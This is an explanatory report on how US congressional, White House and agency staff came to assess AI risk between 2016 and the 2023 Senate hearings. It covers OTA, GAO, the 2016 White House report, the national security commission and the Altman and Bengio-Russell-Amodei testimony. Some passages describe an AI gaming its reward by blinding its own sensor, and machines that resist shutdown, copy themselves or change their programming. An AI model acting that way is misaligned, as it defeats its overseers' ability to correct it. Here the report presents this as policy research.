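# How US congressional, White House and agency staff came to take AI risk seriously

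## How Congress, the White House and federal agencies learn about technology

US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a fairly small group of people: members of Congress and their aides, White House advisers, and agency officials. Between 2016 and 2026, many of them came to treat advanced AI as a possible source of severe harm. Others read much the same research and judged the danger small, remote, or less pressing than competition with China. Most people in both camps are not AI specialists and learn about the technology second-hand, through staff, support agencies and outsiders.

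"AI risk" here means the chance of severe harm from advanced AI, but people who use the phrase can have different harms in mind. Misuse means that a person uses AI to help carry out a biological, nuclear or cyber attack. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. A third kind of harm is large social or economic damage, such as mass unemployment, which can happen without either. An aide can be very worried about biological misuse and still regard loss of control as science fiction, so it matters which harm a given official meant.

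Much of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and what might come after them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at almost all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

### Who does the reading

Every representative and senator has a personal office, where one aide may cover technology along with health care, farming and veterans' affairs. Committee staff work only on their committee's subjects. They plan hearings, talk to witnesses beforehand and draft much of the serious legislation, so they usually know more. Between 1985 and the late 2010s, Congress cut House committee staff by half and Senate committee staff by a fifth, according to figures in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), a paper from R Street, a free-market think tank.

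Congressional aides who contact Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, typically have no instructions beyond "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI," he said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Hammond's foundation trains aides in AI policy, so he has a good view of the gap but also a reason to stress it. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that the gap matters more in Washington than in a parliamentary system because Congress has to write the laws itself, whereas career civil servants do more of the policy development in a parliamentary system.

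In the White House, the staff of the policy councils (the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council) gather the agencies' views and prepare decisions for the president. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on technical questions. Agency specialists have less contact with the president but more direct access to evidence. For example, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models itself, while an aide in a member of Congress's personal office can only read about such tests.

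### What the Congressional Research Service and the GAO supply

Congressional staff can get help from two support agencies that answer to Congress. One of them, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), is part of the Library of Congress. It writes reports on major policy issues, prepares confidential memoranda, gives briefings and answers individual questions. CRS officials told a House committee that about 596 staff produce some 75,000 custom responses a year, according to Citizen Portal, whose hearing summaries are machine-written and deserve some caution. CRS now covers advanced AI as a subject in its own right. Its *Artificial Intelligence* catalog includes an explainer on Executive Order 14409, which deals with controlling advanced AI, and a legal note on whether antitrust law lets companies cooperate on safety.

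The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. It checks how agencies spend money and run programs, mostly because a committee or a law requires it to. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told Senate appropriators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) that requests and mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of the agency's resources. Brown also reported 46 appearances by GAO witnesses at hearings in fiscal year 2025 and more than 640 instances of technical help to members, from data analysis to comments on draft bills.

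### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an agency devoted entirely to technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It grew out of a complaint similar to those now made about AI policy. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. Nine years later Congress created OTA to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technologies.

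Any committee chair could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also start one. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus the director, who had no vote. It set OTA's policies and, according to Transformer, approved the studies. OTA staff then worked with contractors and outside experts and laid out options for Congress without recommending one.

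The Office of Technology Assessment is usually credited with 750 reports in 23 years. That count includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the fullest official history. The office's budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, which Representative Henry Hyde rounded up to $22 million in the floor debate on closing it. Transformer puts that at about $45 million in today's money.

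The most common of critics' three main complaints about the OTA was that it was slow. Participants in a 2018 Georgetown workshop recalled that a report could take 18 months or more. At 18 months, a study begun when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would have reached Congress in May 2024. But Germany kept its own parliamentary technology office, and Transformer notes that the country had a parliamentary study of generative AI within six months of the launch. The delay seems to have come from how the OTA worked, and a successor could work differently.

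Bias is a harder problem. In the 1980s an OTA study cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan, and Senator Jesse Helms later called the office's work on it "pernicious and distorted". Three reviewers picked by the OTA's director commended the study, and Representative Rush Holt argued decades later that the office had been right about the physics. The OTA's evenly split board did not prevent these accusations, because the losing side has a strong incentive to call a technical finding political when it bears on a president's favorite program.

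In 1995, as a new Republican majority was cutting the size of government, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The argument that prevailed was that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard told the House that the OTA had "done a good job" but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so the office still legally exists and needs only an appropriation and a new board to reopen.

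### The partial replacement, and the argument over revival

GAO had done occasional technology assessments since 2002. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans to grow to 140. GAO's *Science and Technology* (March 2025) projected 175 staff for 2025 and reported more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024. GAO as a whole has shrunk since that projection, and Transformer gives the team's size only as "more than 100". Brown's budget request would leave GAO's total workforce 10.2% smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

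Brown also gave the senators a list of the technology assessments that GAO has published or begun since 2019. Several concern AI, covering its use in drug development, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and natural hazard modeling, as well as generative AI's training data and its environmental and human effects. Neither loss of control nor AI-assisted biological weapons appears in any title. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, but because GAO works mostly on request, the list suggests what committees were asking about.

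The science team's position is not secure. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, $200 million below the current level. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) connects the cut to White House anger at GAO's investigations of withheld federal funds. The cut would hurt the science team even though the dispute is not about science. The committee rejected an amendment to add money for GAO by 27 votes to 33, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The full House had not voted on the bill by late July.

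Supporters of a revived OTA say that GAO was never an equal substitute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that GAO, CRS and the National Academies (the independent bodies that advise the government on science) lack the structure and autonomy that made the OTA useful. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2006 that the National Academies try to reach a consensus on what Congress should do, while many members want the options with their pros and cons so they can decide for themselves. Kosar calls the GAO team "better than nothing". He and Zach Graves argued for a new assessment office in the R Street paper, so the idea also has supporters on the right.

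The opposing case relies heavily on a study that Congress ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration. Thomas (2019) reported in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that the study recommended a new science adviser for Congress and stronger versions of the existing bodies. But the academy said it had not evaluated reviving the OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO. The study is therefore a weak argument against revival, though a fair one for using existing bodies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress set up, took this approach in July 2026. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that does not yet have sponsors, would establish the GAO team in law for ten years with $13.4 million a year. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create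 the adviser's office.

Money may be the real obstacle to reviving the OTA. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final law left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum again, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year, so $6 million would pay for little more than a start. The 1972 law also forbids the OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, so a revived office could explain other people's tests of AI models to Congress but probably could not run its own.

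In the meantime company briefings and outside-funded fellows fill part of the gap.

### The documents that reach officials

AI research arrives on a policymaker's desk in several forms, and a reader who takes one for another can go badly wrong.

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint: a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review | The method and result, often within days of the work | Whether any independent specialist has checked it |
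| System card: the report a developer publishes with a model | Which tests the company ran, what it found and which safeguards it added | What the company left out, and whether outsiders would get the same results |
| Model evaluation: a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves | That a model did a task under stated conditions | Whether a failure means inability or a poor test, and how likely real-world harm is |
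| Scenario forecast: a step-by-step account of how the future might go | How a set of assumptions leads to an outcome | Whether the assumptions are true; vivid detail can make a chain of guesses feel likelier than it is |
| Testimony: a witness's statement to a committee | What an expert will assert on the record and defend under questioning | What the witnesses whom the committee did not invite would have said |
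| Briefing memo: a few pages for a busy official | The points that bear on a decision | The doubts and caveats that the writer cut for length |

Bartlett's 1963 complaint closely fits the system card, because the company that built the model also chooses the tests and writes up the results. The results may still be accurate. But reporting a dangerous ability in its own product goes against a developer's commercial interest, so a reassuring result needs outside confirmation more than an alarming one does.

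### Preprints and paywalls

Most academic journals charge for access, and many government offices do not subscribe. Staff in major US and British departments, including some who work on science policy, have borrowed the university logins of interns, written to authors for copies or used pirate sites. The evidence for this is anecdotal, but the difficulty of getting access helps explain why a free preprint can reach more readers in government than a better paper behind a paywall. The problem is smaller for technical AI research, most of which is free online, than for work on law and governance, which researchers often prefer to publish in journals.

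*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) cites an estimate that peer review takes from six months to two years, long enough for a developer to replace the model under study. In its count of US journal papers that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy", the share citing arXiv, the main free archive for AI preprints, rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024. The number of papers citing arXiv still rose in 2024, from 545 to 580, but the total grew much faster.

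These figures describe scholars, not officials, and they are rough. The paper's table gives 31.4% for 2018, but its discussion gives about 10.5%. Suh and his coauthors point out a more direct sign of government use: the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework both cite preprints.

Staff who rely on a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed lose a specialist's check on its method. Reviewers miss plenty of errors, but generalist aides can't check the method themselves, and will probably judge the paper by who wrote it and who passed it along. During the COVID-19 pandemic, politicians and journalists cited preprints that nobody had yet checked, and some of the claims caused confusion.

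### Four levels of engagement

This report sorts what officials did about AI risk into four levels, to distinguish, for example, a speech about the risk from a budget for dealing with it. The levels are the report's own and have no official standing.

A mention is a statement about a risk, such as a senator's warning on the floor that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. The mention becomes an inquiry when the senator's aide calls the researchers who tested the chatbot and asks what it got right. Use means building research into an official text, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology did with the preprints in its framework. Commitment means devoting votes, money or staff, as the Commerce Department did when it hired people to test AI models.

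Some cases fall near the boundary between use and commitment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, devotes its first title to the governance of frontier AI. The draft counts as use of research to the extent that research shaped its text, but it falls short of commitment because a discussion draft requires no votes or money.

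The levels measure engagement rather than alarm. An official who questions the researchers closely and concludes that the danger is remote ranks higher than one who repeats a frightening headline. The public record undercounts the less visible levels because CRS memoranda are confidential, most staff conversations go unrecorded, and drafters reportedly sometimes replace the blog post or preprint that gave them an idea with a more respectable citation before publication. A footnote in an official report is good evidence that someone wanted to cite a paper, but weaker evidence that anyone read it.

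## Before ChatGPT: the 2016 White House report and the National Security Commission on AI

The risk of losing control of AI came up in both the White House and the Senate in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. White House science advisers invited researchers who worked on the problem, cited their papers, and concluded that it deserved study but should not drive policy. Senators raised it briefly, half as a joke, and spent more time on investment, jobs and foreign competition. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which worried mainly that the United States might lose its lead to China.

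### How the White House wrote its report

In May 2016 the White House formed a subcommittee on machine learning with members from 20 departments and agencies. Ed Felten, a computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it. That October the National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy did most of the work on the report.

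Between late May and early July the science office held five public workshops, mostly with universities, on law, social good, the future of the field, safety and control, and economic effects. More than 2,000 people came in person. The office also asked the public for written comments and got 161, most of which opposed broad regulation of AI research.

The footnotes show that officials had found the literature on long-term risk. They cite a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence. They also cite a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, a review of 95 old predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, a ProPublica investigation of racial bias in criminal sentencing software, and a good deal of economics. So ignorance among officials can't explain the later neglect of loss of control.

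### The verdict on superintelligence

The council gave the subject less than a page. It described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the worst version, humans lose control and die out. The council called this a long-standing theme of science fiction that some industry leaders had recently revived, and doubted in a footnote that such explosive growth was possible.

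In the 2016 White House report, the National Science and Technology Council concluded that distant worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy." It held that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. The council thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

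The argument depends on the claim that the two sets of policies match. They probably did, roughly, in 2016, because no AI system was capable enough to be worth testing for catastrophic abilities. But the problems visible then were ones like biased sentencing tools and self-driving cars, and learning to audit those does not teach an agency how to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The two sets of policies diverge as AI systems improve, so somebody has to notice when that happens.

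The council did plan for this. It had asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting close, and they offered several signs:

- a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person
- a single method that could do jobs which had previously needed several
- "transfer learning", in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian

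The council told its subcommittee to watch for such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also asked companies to warn the government when one was near.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write verse without separate training for each task. That looks a lot like the last two signs, though there was still no robot housekeeper. By then the officials who had drawn up the list were gone, because the Obama administration had left office three months after publishing it.

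The forecast behind the verdict was also less certain than it sounded. In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). Yet half the researchers in the Müller and Bostrom survey thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. For both to be right, the probability would have to rise from very low to about 50% in about four years. The council mentioned the survey, called its predictions highly uncertain, and sided with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts.

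### What officials took from the safety research

The most important paper in this history is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a preprint that six researchers posted in June 2016. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He spoke that June at the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh, where several other speakers referred to the paper. In October, the White House report included a long extract from it. If the researchers had waited for peer review, the paper would probably have come out too late for the report.

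The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which makes the paper easy for a non-specialist to follow. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It can't ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to behave well with only occasional checks. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits it learned on a factory floor could be dangerous in an office.

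The National Science and Technology Council copied out the right list of problems but summed them up as the problem of giving intelligent machines common sense. That description fits the wet mop example well, but not the robot that blinds itself, which has found the easiest way to get exactly what its designers reward. The difference matters for policy. The council's explanation is the more comforting one, because a lack of common sense should shrink as systems get smarter, whereas smarter systems may find more loopholes in a badly chosen reward.

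They also heard a proposal much like today's model evaluations. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop that AI systems were too opaque to check by inspection. He said the best available method was to list every kind of bad outcome one could think of and build a specialized test for each. The council added that nobody should deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it was safe and controllable.

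On the four levels of engagement, this episode reached "use", because research on loss of control shaped an official text. It did not reach "commitment". One of the report's 23 recommendations is that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies work together to build a field of AI safety engineering, but it gives no federal agency a task, a budget or a deadline.

### The Senate's first AI hearing

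On November 30, 2016, a Senate Commerce subcommittee under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". It was Congress's first hearing devoted solely to AI, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The four witnesses were Moore; Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond; Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old; and Steve Chien, who worked on autonomous spacecraft for NASA. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) had listed a fifth, a professor of genomic medicine. The panel suited a broad survey of the technology, in which safety was one topic among many.

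Cruz raised the danger himself. "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" he asked, according to Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials. Horvitz answered that nothing like Skynet was close to possible, but that it was worth working now on questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, where one of the witnesses worked.

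The four panelists agreed that there was no imminent threat. Moore called current systems "idiot savants" that could handle only narrow kinds of data. The panelists also agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). The association reported that the advice senators heard most often was to spend more on basic research. It represents computing researchers, so it had an interest in that message, but the written testimony supports its account.

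That testimony gave the senators more information about safety than the Skynet exchange did. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) cited "Concrete Problems" and mentioned the fear that systems might alter their own machinery. He treated this as a research problem and listed possible approaches, such as mathematical proofs that limit a system's behavior, live monitoring, and fail-safe designs from other engineering fields. He also warned that AI could manipulate people's beliefs without their noticing. A staffer would have reached this material only after several pages on hospitals and road accidents.

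Brockman cited the same preprint in *Statement of Greg Brockman*. He wrote that the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and that AI's designers should not repeat the mistake. Yet only one of his six recommendations came under the heading of safety, and it was for regular meetings between government and industry. He also claimed that the field was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". By general he meant systems that could do many tasks and improvise, which is less than human-level AI. Even so, seven weeks earlier the White House had described "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Neither CRA nor Route Fifty records a senator asking about the difference.

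The senators had other concerns as well. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?", as Inverse reported. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how to win the competition for AI talent. Gary Peters of Michigan raised the hope that AI could save some of the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, most of them because of human error. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reported that senators of both parties took the experts seriously. The hearing only just reached inquiry on loss of control, because the subcommittee chairman asked experts about it and then accepted a reassuring answer.

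### Where the China frame came from

The White House report had treated other countries mainly as partners. It recommended watching their progress. Its list of governments with which the United States had discussed AI included Japan and Italy but not China. At the Senate hearing, by contrast, Cruz worried that "China, Russia, or other foreign government" might overtake the United States, and other members agreed. The witnesses encouraged this worry, as was natural for people seeking research money from a subcommittee with "Competitiveness" in its name. Brockman told the senators that America had a lead "but hardly a monopoly", and that Chinese teams had just won the top categories of a leading image recognition contest.

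In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the argument became much easier to make. The following year Congress used the annual defense bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would advise on how to develop AI for national security and defense.

Leaders in Congress chose most of the commission's 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Three of the four witnesses from the 2016 hearing, Horvitz, Moore and Chien, were also members, which suggests that only a small group of people explained AI to the government.

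Senator Bartlett's 1963 complaint that Congress took advice from people who stood to gain from it also applies to the commission. Several commissioners worked for companies that sold computing services to the Pentagon or hoped to. The commission met in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings. But unlike a congressional office, it had more than two years to work, access to classified material, and a full-time staff under Yll Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official. It also sent Congress recommendations in time for each year's defense bill.

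The commission's final report, published in March 2021, was more than 750 pages long. Its central warning was that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It called for non-defense spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. In 2015 the government had spent about $1.1 billion on all unclassified AI research, although the two figures do not cover quite the same spending.

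The commission's report had a separate chapter on safety, under the heading "justified confidence", the phrase from the White House report. The commissioners wanted much more testing of military and intelligence systems, before and after deployment. They saw testing as a way to field AI sooner, because commanders would not use systems they did not trust and Congress would not pay for them. The commissioners came closest to discussing loss of control when they wrote about weapons. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but warned that automated systems could escalate a conflict by accident, and wanted the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They wrote little about the idea that a general-purpose AI might resist its operators.

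Some of the commission's proposals became law. In the defense act that passed at the start of 2021, Congress set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, which the commission had backed, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in 2024. In the same act, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the AI Risk Management Framework. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the domestic chip industry. The commission had pressed for chip subsidies, but so had the industry, and a pandemic chip shortage probably persuaded more members than either. When ChatGPT launched, Congress had not enacted proposals for an academy to train technologists for government or a technology council under the vice president.

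The commission therefore reached the level of commitment on competition with China, and arguably on testing, but it hardly went beyond mentioning loss of control.

### Was it a reasonable judgment?

The state of the technology is the best argument in defense of the officials of 2016. Image software could be fooled into seeing an object in random noise. Another program had labeled photographs of dark-skinned people as gorillas, even though it did well in its general tests. Someone who had just read about these failures had good reason to find Skynet far-fetched.

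Officials also could not get a clear answer from researchers, whose estimates for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In the review of 95 predictions, most forecasters since 1950 had put human-level AI about 20 years away, so it was sensible to discount the next such prediction.

Other harms were easier to act on. ProPublica had evidence about a particular sentencing tool that judges used. Economists could measure job losses, and voters could complain about them. In its report, the White House promised one follow-up study by the end of the year, on jobs. Five White House offices contributed to that study, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which came out that December. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) shows that Congress talked about AI far more in the next few years, but a count of mentions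 does not separate fear of AI from enthusiasm for it.

A good reply to this draws largely on the White House report's own footnotes. One cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. Officials were skeptical only of people who predicted general AI by 2040, but the finding is just as much a reason to distrust a confident statement that it would not arrive by 2036.

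Delay is also harmful when preparation takes years. A government can't hire model testers, write secure procedures and win companies' cooperation in the few months after a dangerous system appears. The witnesses of 2016 made this point when they told the senators to start thinking early. A small permanent team to track the milestones and fund safety research would have cost very little compared with a $1.1 billion research budget.

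On balance, the officials were right to put most of their effort into problems they could see. Their mistake was to treat regular monitoring, a precaution that needed few resources, as if it competed with that work. The White House report recommended the monitoring, but nobody funded it or wrote it into law.

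## The Senate's hearings and closed forums of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, a Senate subcommittee asked OpenAI whether the government should license AI companies. For the rest of 2023, senators of both parties learned about AI from experts, first in public hearings and then in closed forums as well. Several said that what they heard frightened them, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by the end of 2024.

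### The hearing with Sam Altman

On May 16, 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a Judiciary subcommittee hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. This was the first of six hearings called "Oversight of AI", which Blumenthal led with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI and the best-known witness, told the senators that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, including for dangerous capabilities. He suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a critic of current AI, wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of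 AI rather than for the technology itself. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, she disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals.

In one exchange, Blumenthal read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world in many different ways, but did not name any of them (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

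Someone on Blumenthal's side had found one of the bluntest warnings any AI executive had made, but Blumenthal presented it as a remark about employment. He may have been softening the question on purpose.

Hawley cited a preprint, about a month old, which found that a language model trained on what a group of people reads and watches can predict how the group will answer a survey. He asked what would happen when campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to steer undecided voters. Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. Marcus pointed the senators to another preprint, on how opinionated chatbots change their users' views. So new research could reach a senator within weeks, though in this case it was about elections.

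Four senators, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. John Kennedy of Louisiana was warier. HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill* quotes his hypotheses that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone.

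### Bengio, Russell and Amodei

The witnesses at the July hearing worried mainly about where AI was heading. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had pioneered many of the methods behind modern AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had worked for a decade on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Dario Amodei, first author of the "Concrete Problems" preprint that the White House had used in 2016, now ran Anthropic. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists five of the subcommittee's eleven members as present.

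Amodei presented new research from Anthropic, which had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that models at the time could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei told the senators there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI could fill in all the missing pieces, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Anthropic had already briefed government officials in private, and Amodei said all of them found the results disquieting.

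The senators could not check any of this from what Amodei told them. His opening statement contained no test scores, and the extrapolation assumed both that models would keep improving and that missing knowledge was the main obstacle for an attacker. Anthropic presented itself as the safety-minded developer, so it had less to lose by raising alarm than most of its rivals did, and its warning about its own product deserved less credit for candor than such warnings normally do.

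Bengio told the senators that he and other leading researchers had thought AI was decades or even centuries away from matching human intelligence, and now believed it could be a few years or decades away. That range is too wide to help much with planning, but he argued for preparing for the five-year case because defenses would take longer than that to build. He asked for licensing, and for secure laboratories to study how to protect society from rogue AI.

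Russell said nobody knew what objectives language models had absorbed from imitating people. He proposed a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also proposed recalling systems that break the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

Blumenthal or his staff had clearly read the written testimony. He retold Russell's anecdote about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. He also spoke of a machine that resists being turned off, and wanted an agency that would fund research on countermeasures as well as write rules. But he shortened the forecast for the worst biological dangers, saying that witnesses had put them two years away, perhaps less. Amodei had said two to three years and called it a risk.

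In the first round of questions, Blumenthal asked about the 2024 election because, he explained, nothing focused Congress's attention better. Hawley, whose nightmare was an AI industry controlled by two or three corporations, questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 percent of the company. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake campaign videos and phone scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy, and described how the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared.

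The hearing did return to the extreme risks. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised senators and witnesses for a substantive discussion of existential risk in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). The writer of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, set out to jot down a handful of quotes on the subject and was surprised by how many there were. Both pieces come from people who wanted senators to discuss extinction, so they noticed it more than others would have. Even so, the hearing seriously examined loss of control, in contrast to Cruz's question about Skynet.

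Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, described the session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year and reported that both parties were unanimous about regulating the technology. Blumenthal and Hawley had by then introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that social media platforms have. Blumenthal listed licensing and independent audits among the rules he thought both parties could accept.

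### A study of the whole series

The subcommittee held its third hearing on September 12, with witnesses from Nvidia, Microsoft and Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Later hearings dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026) analyzed all six hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings.

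Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into themes. She coded individual statements, typically about three lines long. While coding, she wrote memos on what the participants all took for granted about AI. Two ideas guided what she looked for: the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests are, and Langdon Winner's idea that early beliefs about a technology can fix how a society governs it.

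Her table of witnesses lists eight people purely as members of the technology industry and five more with present or past ties to it. The others are academics, media executives and lobbyists, and one state official. The table includes no union leader, environmental group or federal official. (Her text puts industry at ten of sixteen participants, which does not fit a table of 21.)

Leach found three shared assumptions. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman had said that his tools might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet, and senators repeated the hope without the caveat. Russell valued the benefits at $14 quadrillion or more. The second was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Booker had used the same image. Blumenthal predicted that no pause would happen because the industry was in a gold rush. The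 third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build American values into AI and have to stay ahead of China. She argues that these assumptions let senators overlook existing harms such as discrimination, scams and energy use.

The quotations are good evidence that both sides used these ideas, but much weaker evidence that senators got them from industry. Booker's view that technology makes this the best time to be alive, for example, probably owes little to any witness. Leach coded alone, so her coding can't be compared with a second reader's. She also gives representative examples rather than counts, so a reader can't tell whether a theme took up two hours or ten minutes.

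In the official record, Klobuchar was asking for guardrails, and for America to write its own instead of deferring to other countries, when she spoke of an "American way of putting things in place". Leach cites the phrase to illustrate nationalism, and then cites a chief executive who wanted a hands-off approach. Altman and Blumenthal had both proposed licensing, which would let the government refuse permission, yet Leach writes that neither would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power.

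Her point about lost caveats is more convincing, and it applies to claims about danger as well as benefits. When politicians repeat an expert's statement, they usually drop the hedge first, as Blumenthal did when he shortened Amodei's forecast.

### The closed forums

On September 13, 2023, the day after the third hearing, a Senate working group held the first of that autumn's nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, had formed the group with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group had already arranged three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified.

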